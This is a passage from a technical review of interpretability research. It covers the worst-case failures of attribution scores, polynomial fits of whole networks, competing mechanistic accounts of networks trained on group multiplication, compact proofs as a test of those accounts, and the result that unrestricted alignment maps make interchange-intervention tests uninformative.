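Under these conditions, any rule that uses the scores to tell apart any two local behaviours does no better than random guessing in the worst case. Its rate of correct detections is then no higher than its rate of false alarms.

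A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, so that completeness makes the score f(1) − f(0). Three models all have f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The first is f(x) = x. The second climbs to 1.1 at x = 0.9 and then falls with slope −1. The third climbs to 1 at x = 0.9 and stays flat. All three score 1, but a small increase in the input raises the first model's output, lowers the second's and doesn't change the third's. We can also keep the first model the same between 0.9 and 1.1 but change it elsewhere so that f(0) = 5, which makes its score −4.

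The general proof adjusts the slopes outside the neighbourhood until the score takes any desired value, then uses linearity to extend the result to many inputs. Two models with opposite local behaviour can therefore have identical scores, and any rule based on the scores must give the same answer for both. The plain gradient avoids this problem for sufficiently small changes because it depends only on the model's behaviour near the input.

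A Shapley value of zero can also mislead, because the input may still affect the outcome. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the results. But suppose that either of two criteria alone lowers an outcome by 1, while both together leave it unchanged. Each criterion then has a Shapley value of zero, yet dropping one and keeping the other changes the outcome.

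### Replies and remedies

The theorem is about worst cases, but Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that such failures are not limited to awkward models that training rarely produces. First, they show that for simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve, the score has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time under mild conditions on the baseline. Second, they trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved single inputs by up to 10% of their range, and compared the networks' responses with predictions based on the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost all cases. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image test may be too harsh, since it changes single pixels and people usually read heatmaps by region.

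For a model with one input, one can also fairly reply that the scores describe the output's total change from its baseline value, not its response to small changes. With several inputs, completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the change in output when all the inputs return to the baseline at once. For example, hiding just "never" changes the output by 3, although its score is 1.

Asking only for a ranking of the inputs doesn't always help either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are collinear, meaning that some of them nearly determine others. If two inputs always agree in the data, one trained model may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model then has to change from one to the other, so it isn't stable.

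Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model. For example, a researcher can test whether a watermark affects a diagnosis by changing the watermark's pixels and running the model. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether 5% changes in ten pixels change the output by 1%, finding over 90% of real effects with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this works only for narrow questions. Bilodeau and colleagues also concede that most attribution methods are correct for linear models, and that their proof covers only the most common version of SHAP.

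*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) gives each input a curve rather than a single number, and writes a network's output as the sum of these curves plus a remainder for interactions. On a synthetic test with known curves, the method scored 0.989 out of 1 for reproducing them, compared with 0.966 for a version of SHAP and 0.922 for Integrated Gradients. A small remainder is informative because most functions of several inputs are not nearly additive. For the function xy, with both inputs independent and centred on zero, the curves are flat and the remainder contains everything, which correctly shows that the output comes entirely from the interaction.

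### A polynomial for the whole network

The objections so far apply to expansions and scores that depend on one starting point or baseline. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) instead choose the polynomial g that minimizes the average squared error E[(f(x) − g(x))²] over a distribution of inputs. The ReLU's kink is not a problem because the calculation uses averages, not derivatives at a point. For networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, these averages have exact formulas.

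For a single ReLU, for example, whose input x has mean 0 and variance 1, the best line is 0.4 + 0.5x, which accounts for 73% of the variance in the output. The best quadratic is about 0.2 + 0.5x + 0.2x², which accounts for 97%.

Belrose and Rigg trained a network with one hidden layer to recognize handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. Their quadratic approximations captured over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs and helped show how the network changed during training. From about step 500 to step 4,000, the best linear fit became steadily worse while the quadratic fit stayed nearly constant, so most of what the network added was quadratic.

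The fit also supported predictions about interventions. The linear approximation depends on only ten directions in the space of images. Removing the four most important directions from every image pushed the network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to chance, although people could still read the digits. The approximations' accuracy fell at almost the same rate as the network's. None of the attribution scores above has a comparable test on the whole network.

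The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a single ReLU already reaches 97% on bell-curve inputs, and a wide layer of ReLUs with random weights and no offsets should reach about the same. Much of the fit may therefore come from the shape of the ReLU rather than from anything the network learned. The directions that damaged its accuracy are better evidence about this particular network.

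The figure also applies only to the inputs used to compute it, which were artificial images drawn from a mixture of bell curves that approximates the digit data. The fit can be poor on other inputs. For example, at x = 10 the quadratic above gives about 25, while the ReLU gives 10. Explaining most of the variance also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the missing 5% could change whether an ambiguous digit is classified as a 4 or a 9.

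The number of coefficients is another limit. With 784 pixels there are 307,720 squares and products, or about 3 million quadratic coefficients for the ten digits. A person can't inspect that many, though they can look at the most important directions as pictures. The exact calculation was already too large for the artificial images, so Belrose and Rigg started from a simpler distribution and adjusted the coefficients by gradient descent. They leave transformers to future work and consider degree two the practical maximum for layers with tens of thousands of inputs.

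## When two accounts of one network both fit, how can they be told apart?

A polynomial fitted to a whole network describes what the network computes but not how. The most thorough attempts to find the mechanism have used small networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Mathematicians understand this task completely, researchers can test every possible input, and most of the networks have a single hidden layer. Even so, two teams who studied the same kind of network within a year of each other reached different conclusions about how it works.

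### Groups, cosets and representations

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The rule must satisfy (ab)c = a(bc), one element must leave all the others unchanged, and each element must have an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, in which 9 + 5 = 2. The 120 shuffles of five objects also form a group, called S5. In S5, ab means doing shuffle b first and then shuffle a, and the order usually matters.

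A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. On the clock, 0, 3, 6 and 9 form a subgroup, because adding any two of them gives one of the four. Combining each member of a subgroup with the same element of the group gives a coset. For example, adding 1 to each of those numbers gives the coset 1, 4, 7 and 10. In S5, the 24 shuffles that don't move the object in place 1 form a subgroup. Its cosets sort all 120 shuffles into five sets of 24, according to where they send that object. If we combine with the fixed element on the other side, the cosets sort the shuffles by which object they bring to place 1.

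A representation assigns each element g a matrix ρ(g) so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For a clock, the matrices can be rotations of the plane. For S5, each shuffle permutes the coordinates of a list of five numbers, which gives a 5 × 5 matrix. All these matrices leave the list (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and removing that direction leaves 4 × 4 matrices, which form the standard representation. It is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into smaller ones. S5 has seven irreducible representations, of sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The two of size 1 are the trivial representation, which assigns 1 to every shuffle, and the sign representation, which assigns 1 if the shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

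Every function f on S5 has a Fourier expansion over these seven:

f(g) = Σ_ρ tr( A_ρ ρ(g) ), where A_ρ = (d_ρ/120) Σ_h f(h) ρ(h⁻¹).

Here d_ρ is the size of the matrices, and tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The coefficient matrices A_ρ contain 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120 numbers, exactly as many as f has values. Like the Boolean Fourier expansion, this expansion always exists. The two teams disagreed about how the networks use the few terms that remain after training.

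### Addition modulo 113

The research began with *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. The network first memorized its training examples, which were 30% of all pairs, and only much later began to answer the rest correctly. Researchers call this delay grokking.

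Any function on this clock is a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies. The trained network relied on only five, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues concluded that it works as follows, with w = 2πk/113 for each frequency:

1. Look up the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. Combine them into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and similarly for the sine.
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), and add up the scores over the five frequencies.

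The right answer scores highest because it makes every cosine equal to 1. A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 and 112/113 is almost a full turn. Over all five frequencies, with equal weights, that answer scores about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account with ablations, which delete or replace parts of a network. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores sharply raised the loss (the average error), while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple polynomials in the sines and cosines of one frequency raised the loss by only 3%. The neurons affect the scores through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing these directions raised the loss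 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

A network's sparsity may be visible only in the Fourier basis of the right group. Networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime seemed to need every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the use of the Fourier transform for addition. The non-zero numbers modulo a prime also form a group under multiplication, and the network is sparse in that group's Fourier basis. Modulo 7, for example, every non-zero number is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵ = 5, so one can multiply by adding exponents, as the network does.

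### Matrices or cosets?

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the account from clocks to all finite groups. The sine and cosine of wa are the entries of a rotation matrix, so the trigonometric identities amount to multiplying two such matrices. It proposed that a network trained on any finite group looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab.

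The main example was a network with 128 hidden neurons trained on S5. The traces for the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in its scores, and its input weights contained almost nothing from the other representations. Of its neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation, seven belonged to the sign, and two were always off. Deleting the part of the activations that matched the standard ρ(ab) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

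Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on S5 and on shuffles of six objects. They found that the networks again concentrated on a few representations, but found no evidence that they stored or multiplied matrices, apart from the 1 × 1 matrices of the sign. Each neuron's input from either shuffle was nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

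One such neuron helps to test whether the combined shuffle ab sends the object in place 1 to place 5. Shuffle b moves that object to some intermediate place, and shuffle a fills place 5 from some place. The combined shuffle passes the test exactly when these two places are the same. The neuron can detect this by addition:

1. Give the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.
2. Add the value of the place from which a fills place 5, and subtract the value of the place to which b moves the object.
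3. If the places match, the result is zero and the neuron stays off. If they differ, the result is positive or negative. The ReLU passes on the positive results, and a partner neuron with opposite signs handles the negative ones.

There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, and their results together identify the shuffle.

Much of the evidence fits both accounts. The trace of a 5 × 5 shuffle matrix is the number of objects that stay in place, and the trace in the standard representation is that number minus 1. For the shuffle abc⁻¹, the number that stay in place equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, which is also the number of the 25 tests that ab and c both pass. A network that multiplies matrices and a network that counts shared cosets can therefore give every answer the same score, apart from a constant. The concentration on the standard representation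 doesn't separate them either, because a function that depends only on where one object goes has Fourier terms only in the trivial and standard representations. Neither does deleting those terms, since that would ruin both networks.

Evidence from inside the network does separate the accounts. For each neuron, Stander and colleagues added up the variances within the cosets of a subgroup and divided by the overall variance. For random numbers and the five cosets described above, this ratio would be about 5. In 228 networks, more than 99% of neurons had a ratio below 1 for some subgroup, and most of those had a ratio below one millionth. The matrix account doesn't predict this. It also doesn't predict that the average loss would fall from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³ when they replaced the ReLU with the absolute value. The improvement makes sense under the coset account, because one neuron with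 the absolute value can compute what two partner neurons compute with the ReLU.

### How the neurons fit together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, argued that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but not how they combine. The matrix account doesn't explain how the neurons carry out multiplication. The coset account doesn't specify which values the neurons use or most of what their output weights do. It also doesn't explain why each neuron contains a single representation, since functions that are constant on cosets usually mix several.

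Wu and colleagues start from the fact that the standard representation permutes five evenly spaced vectors u₁, …, u₅ in four-dimensional space. In their account, each neuron has a pair of these vectors, uᵢ and uⱼ, and adds the following to the score of answer c:

−( uᵢ · ρ(c)uⱼ ) × ReLU( uᵢ · ρ(a)v − v · ρ(b)uⱼ ).

The ReLU part is a coset neuron. Since ρ(b) maps uⱼ to one of the five vectors, v · ρ(b)uⱼ can take only the five values v_k = v · u_k, which correspond to 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 above. In this account, all 25 pairs of vectors are also present and use the same v, and the output weights lower the scores of exactly those answers that send the object in place j to place i.

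With these additions, one can prove that the circuit works. Apart from an amount that is the same for every answer, the 25 neurons together subtract

Σ_k ReLU( v_{π(k)} − v_k ), with π = a⁻¹cb⁻¹,

from the score of c. If c = ab, then π moves nothing and the penalty is zero. Otherwise, as long as the five values are all different, some of the differences are non-zero. They add up to zero, so at least one is positive, and the wrong answer gets a penalty. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, that penalty is at least 2. The penalty depends only on π, so every pair of inputs produces the same list of 120 penalties in a different order. Checking one pair therefore checks all 14,400.

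This account also explains why networks in Chughtai and colleagues' 50 training runs on S5 learned the standard representation far more often than the other four-dimensional one. The smallest set of vectors that the other representation permutes has ten members, so its circuit needs 100 neurons instead of the 25 needed for the standard representation.

### Proofs as a test

A circuit that could compute a network's outputs may not be the one the trained network uses. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing an account by using it to prove something about the network, such as a minimum accuracy. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but it is the longest proof. An account that captures the mechanism should allow a shorter one. The proof has to hold even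 if the account is wrong, so it must assume the worst about everything the account leaves out. A mistaken or incomplete account therefore weakens the guarantee without making it false.

Wu and colleagues turned this into a program with four steps:

1. Use the account and the trained weights to build an idealized network.
2. Calculate the idealized network's margin, the gap between its score for the right answer and its best score for a wrong one.
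3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can depart from the idealized ones.
4. Count the input pairs whose margin exceeds this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

Wu and colleagues ran it on 100 networks trained on S5. Brute force certified an accuracy of 100% and took 2.20 seconds per network on average. The program based on cosets certified 0% for every network. The one based on their own account certified 50.4% on average and took 0.75 seconds. Its bounds were near 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for the rest. In many of the networks where it failed, they found that v differed between neurons or some of the 25 pairs were missing. On the 55% of networks without either defect, the average bound was 91.7%.

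The 91.7% somewhat overstates the account's success, because Wu and colleagues identified the two defects only after seeing which networks failed. For networks trained on S5 in general, 50.4% is the fairer figure. But the failures also show that the test can catch mistakes. All 100 networks had neurons with a single representation and constant values on cosets, so all 100 would have passed the earlier checks.

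The coset account could still be true despite its 0% bound. Its idealized networks had positive margins, but the program's limit on how far the real network might depart from them was larger than those margins, because the program had to assume the worst about the output weights and everything else the account leaves open. Wu and colleagues concede that someone might find a less pessimistic way to turn cosets into a proof. They regard a high bound as strong evidence for an account and a low bound as only weak evidence against it.

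Estimating accuracy doesn't require such a proof. If a network answers 300 random pairs correctly, we can be 95% confident that its accuracy is above 99%, without knowing anything about its mechanism. The proof is valuable because making it short requires knowing something about that mechanism. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the tightness of the bound to measure an account's accuracy, and how little computation the proof takes to check to measure its simplicity. Improving one tends to worsen the other, as with the two parts of a description length.

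### Extensions and disagreements

The account of modular addition had a black box too, since Nanda and colleagues had not explained how the neurons multiply sines and cosines. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, opened it for networks that use a variant called the "pizza" algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues had described in 2023. These networks average the points for a and b on a circle, which gives a point at half the required angle, and the neurons then double the angle. Yip and colleagues showed that the neurons do this by approximating an integral over a full turn:

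∫ ReLU( cos(s + φ) ) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2s − t).

Each neuron has its own φ and supplies one rectangle under the curve. This account let Yip and colleagues bound the neurons' error in time proportional to the number of parameters, without running the network on every input.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, favor the coset account and extend it to addition on a clock. Because 113 is prime, a clock with 113 hours has no subgroups except the whole clock and zero alone, so exact cosets can't explain addition there. McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a run of evenly spaced hours, such as 0, 8, 16 and 24, and prove that first-layer ReLU neurons that follow a single wave are active only on such runs. In their view, the pizza algorithm and Nanda and colleagues' original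 one are versions of one algorithm, in which each frequency narrows down the answer. They also prove that six random frequencies are enough on this clock to put the right answer ahead by a tenth of the maximum score, with a probability of at least 95%.

Single-wave neurons appeared in many networks with one to four layers, which is good evidence that the pattern is general. It is weaker evidence for the coset account over the matrix account, because the matrix account also predicts single waves. Any wave is positive on one stretch of each cycle, so a single-wave neuron must be active on an approximate coset whichever account is right.

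*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves part of what the earlier teams observed. Its networks have one hidden layer, which squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU, and are trained on all pairs of group elements. For any finite group, training almost surely leaves each neuron with one irreducible representation and its complex conjugate, at least in an approximation for small scores. The neuron's coefficient matrices also have rank one, so its weight for element g has the form p · ρ(g)q, where ρ is the representation and p and q are fixed vectors.

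The weights in Wu and colleagues' account also have this form, but one of the vectors belongs to a set that the representation permutes, which He and colleagues' theorem doesn't require. With arbitrary p and q, the weights in the standard representation generally take 120 different values on S5, so they aren't constant on cosets. The cosets may therefore depend on the ReLU. The two kinds of network also differ in which representations they learn. He and colleagues find that larger representations turn up more often, while Chughtai and colleagues never saw a network learn the largest one of S5.

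*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies products of k group elements and proves that two-layer networks learn them one irreducible representation at a time. The number of neurons these networks need grows exponentially with k. The paper also constructs recurrent networks that multiply in one element at a time and deeper networks that multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel. So even for one group and one task, the Fourier expansion does not determine the order in which a network combines the elements.

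### Could the test work on large models?

So far, compact proofs have worked only on very small networks. Gross and colleagues developed them on 151 one-layer transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. The table gives average results for three of the 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Certified accuracy |
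|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Separate the network's paths and check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full account and check only pairs | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Separating the paths cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. Going further saves much less computation and loses another 25 points.

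The main obstacle is small errors that follow no known pattern. The network's attention depends on a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation to the product is very accurate. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. This would be a serious problem for a language model with dozens of layers, even with a good account of each layer.

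A proof of accuracy also needs an exact definition of the right answer. Group multiplication has one, but most tasks people give language models don't. Step 3 of Wu and colleagues' program needs no such definition, so one could still try to prove a limit on how far a model can differ from a simplified version of itself. That seems most feasible for a single component with a narrow job. For whole models, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of how errors typically combine. With such estimates, an account would still have to reduce the computation needed, but a mistaken account could produce a bound that is too high.

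## Do matching interventions show which algorithm a network runs?

Researchers who study language models usually rely on a weaker test than compact proofs. They propose an algorithm, change one of its variables, make the matching change inside the network, and check whether both give the same answer. If the answers always match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, and researchers commonly say that the network implements it. How much this establishes depends on what counts as the matching change, though the test looks like good evidence by Woodward's standard because it concerns what would happen if things were different.

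### Swapping one variable

Psychologists test abstract reasoning by showing someone two pairs of objects and asking whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. In symbols, this is (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). An obvious algorithm computes two inner variables, L (whether x₁ and x₂ match) and R (whether x₃ and x₄ match), and outputs yes if L and R agree.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network for this task. Its first four neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃), and later neurons combine the results. The first two neurons have equal activations exactly when x₁ = x₂, so together they correspond to L. The other two correspond to R. With inputs of 0 and 1, a test of L goes as follows:

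1. Choose a base input, such as (1, 1, 1, 0). Here L is yes and R is no, so the answer is no. The four activations are 0, 0, 1, 0.
2. Choose a source input, such as (1, 0, 1, 1). Here L is no, and the activations are 1, 0, 0, 0.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but with L taken from the source. Now L and R are both no, so the answer is yes.
4. Run the network on the base input, but with the first two activations taken from the source. The four activations are now 1, 0, 1, 0, and the network also answers yes.

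Researchers call this an interchange intervention. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

### Alignment maps

Training rarely gives each variable its own neurons. Geiger and other co-authors had earlier looked for L and R in a network trained on this task. They didn't find the two variables in separate sets of neurons, but found them after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer.

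A rotation is one kind of alignment map, a reversible rule φ that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of equally many numbers. Some of these numbers belong to L, some to R, and the rest to neither. To swap L, one applies φ to the base and source activations, copies L's numbers from the source list into the base list, converts the result back with φ⁻¹, and runs the rest of the network. Distributed alignment search adjusts φ by gradient descent to make the swaps give the algorithm's answers as often as possible.

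This creates a risk that φ itself performs the algorithm's computation. For example, in a circuit that Geiger and colleagues discuss, D₁ records whether x₁ = x₂, but nothing else in the circuit uses D₁. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. We can describe this circuit in new coordinates by setting L = D₁ and R = (D₁ = D₂). R then correctly records whether x₃ = x₄, but the circuit itself never compares L with R.

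Suppose L is yes and R is no for the base input, so D₁ is yes and D₂ is no. If we copy L = no from a source input and keep R = no, converting back gives D₁ = no. Since R = no means that D₁ and D₂ differ, D₂ becomes yes. The output changes to yes, as the algorithm requires. Every other swap works too, so the accuracy is 100%. Yet changing D₁ alone never affects the output, because the conversion back compared L with R and wrote the result into D₂.

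### The alignment theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. If φ can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. One can list the possible inputs one by one. This is true of texts, and of digital images of a given size.
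2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one pattern of activations that leads to it without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in a suitable order of layers, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
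5. The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are mild. The second can fail in a ReLU network, which may map different inputs to the same activations. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, it almost surely holds for transformers with random weights. The third can fail for language models that cannot produce certain words.

For an algorithm with one inner variable, the idea of the proof is as follows:

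1. Let φ turn each pattern of activations that a real input produces into a list in which every single number identifies the whole pattern. This is possible because there are only countably many such patterns but uncountably many real numbers. As with the digit codes behind the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, one number then carries the entire input, and therefore the value of any variable.
2. If nobody swaps anything, φ⁻¹ simply undoes φ, and the network answers correctly because it solves the task.
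3. A swap between two inputs with different activations produces a mixed list, with one number from the source and the rest from the base. No real input produces this list, so we are still free to choose what φ⁻¹ does with it.
4. The mixed list identifies both inputs, so it determines the algorithm's answer after the swap. Let φ⁻¹ convert the list into an unused pattern of activations that makes the network give this answer. Near any pattern that leads to an answer there are uncountably many others that do, so each mixed list can have its own.

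With more variables, the construction proceeds layer by layer.

The map φ⁻¹ is thus a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. For 1,000 inputs and one variable, it needs 999,000 entries, one for each ordered pair of different inputs. The network only has to turn certain activations into "yes" and others into "no". Every network that meets the assumptions therefore aligns perfectly under an unrestricted map, so such alignment can't show which algorithm any one of them uses.

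The proof requires the network to solve the task in only one case, when no swap changes anything. So a network that fails at the task might still pass nearly every test that swaps values between different inputs.

### Aligning networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues' experiments support this. They first tested small networks, each with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, on the task with two pairs. In trained networks, linear maps (in practice, rotations and reflections) worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the variables are. This difference disappeared when they used a reversible neural network as φ, which gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. In networks with random weights, the most complex maps still reached over 80% accuracy.

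One algorithm stayed near 50%, the chance level. It copies x₁ forward unchanged and does all the comparing at the end. For this algorithm, a map could fit more than 99% of 1,000 training swaps but no more than 55% of 1.28 million. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a φ of a given size can represent it or that training will find it. Geiger and colleagues stress how hard such maps were to find, but the same kind of φ succeeded for the other algorithms.

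The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In the indirect-object task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's single variable records whether the giver was named first or second.

Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But with complex maps, the algorithm aligned perfectly with models of every size when their weights were random. It also aligned, less accurately, with the trained versions of the two models that never learned the task. For the largest model, an eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect alignment throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps gave nearly perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly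 followed the model's own.

The complex maps failed the null comparison with random models. Linear maps did much better, but they were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even a linear map may contribute part of the solution.

The learned maps worked on sentences outside their training data, so they weren't pure lookup tables, but those sentences reused the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested the largest model with entirely new names, even complex maps could no longer align the algorithm with the random version. On the trained version, complex maps still worked perfectly and linear maps worked fairly well.

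### Many explanations of one small network

Several explanations can fit even when the maps are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two algorithms for XOR are "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The network is small enough to search exhaustively, so they tried both of the usual ways to find an explanation.

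One way to explain how a network does a task is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that does the task on its own, and then interpret its neurons. A search for circuits found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. Another way is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match it. A search using only two algorithms found 159 alignments with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. These alignments only sorted the activations of chosen neurons into zeros and ones.

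As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one alignment, and none had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because the network had fewer spare neurons.

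These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. A circuit with one unnecessary neuron counts as a separate circuit, and a network can compute the same thing in two places. XOR also has only four inputs apart from noise, so there are 16 pairs of base and source to test a variable with. A richer task offers more tests, but size alone may not solve the problem. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

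Méloux and colleagues consider whether a unique explanation is necessary. If the purpose is to predict or control the network, several explanations may serve equally well. This view is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the network runs one of these algorithms and not another. They also doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would identify the right explanation, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

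### Rocks and automata

Philosophers had already debated a similar problem. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between finitely many states according to fixed rules. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock's exact physical state changes all the time, so we can label its states in the first and third minutes "A" and those in the second and fourth "B". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, as required, but here too the match comes from a lookup table, which assigns a label to each physical state.

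David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an implementation must also support counterfactuals. The rock would have to behave as the automaton does even if it were in a different state or received a different input. Chalmers also required the automaton's state to have several components, each with its own counterpart in the object, and the causal relations among the counterparts to match those among the components.

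This reply still works for rocks, because a rock doesn't solve the two-pair task and so the alignment theorem doesn't apply to it. But the reply doesn't help with networks that do solve the task. For those networks, every swap is a counterfactual, every variable has its own coordinate, and every swap gives the right result under the theorem's map. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument.

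The theorem covers only values that real inputs or other swaps can produce, but testing more counterfactuals wouldn't exclude the circuit with the unused D₁, which passes for every possible combination of L and R. Requiring each variable to correspond to its own set of neurons would exclude that circuit, but it would also exclude trained networks whose variables appear only after a rotation.

### Restricting the map

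A match under intervention is therefore informative only if the map is restricted. The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. It is reasonable to expect linear codes because later layers can read them easily and researchers have found many in language models. But some networks use other codes, such as small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence, which can store a symbol's position in the length of a vector. Linear maps would miss this. Sutter and colleagues call the choice a dilemma, because linear maps may miss real structure while unrestricted maps find structure everywhere.

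Linear maps can also make a model appear to have structure it lacks. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider the deliberately absurd hypothesis that a language model uses a plural verb whenever the subject is feminine. Suppose the model contains two numbers, g and s. The number g is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", but does not affect the verb. The number s makes the next verb singular when negative and plural when positive, and is −1 for both subjects.

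The linear map u = g, v = s − g gives a new set of coordinates. For "the man", u = −1 and v = 0. Copying u = 1 from "the woman" and converting back gives s = v + u = 1, so the verb becomes plural. For "the woman", v = −2, so copying u = −1 from "the man" gives s = −2 − 1 = −3, and the verb stays singular. Both results fit the absurd hypothesis only because the map connected g to s.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can produce matching interventions whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. They also trained such maps on real models, each a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. With one of these maps, the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural in Pythia-1B.

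Their other main example is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. To add 27 and 64, one carries a 1 from the ones column and gets 91. If a model has a variable for the carry, replacing it with "no carry" should give 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, rotations could not produce this effect reliably, but the slightly more flexible maps could. Deleting the two directions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random directions left it at 99.1% on average. A similar map could also make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition requires. The deletion test isn't conclusive, because the model may have compensated for the deleted directions, but together the two results suggest that the map created the connection between those directions and the answer.

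A second option is to penalize the map's complexity, as the minimum description length principle would. This would rule out a table with 999,000 entries. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers faced the same trade-off with probes (small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations) and never agreed on how to handle it. Simple maps can also mislead. The map in the gender example needs only one subtraction, and the map for the circuit with the unused D₁ needs only one comparison.

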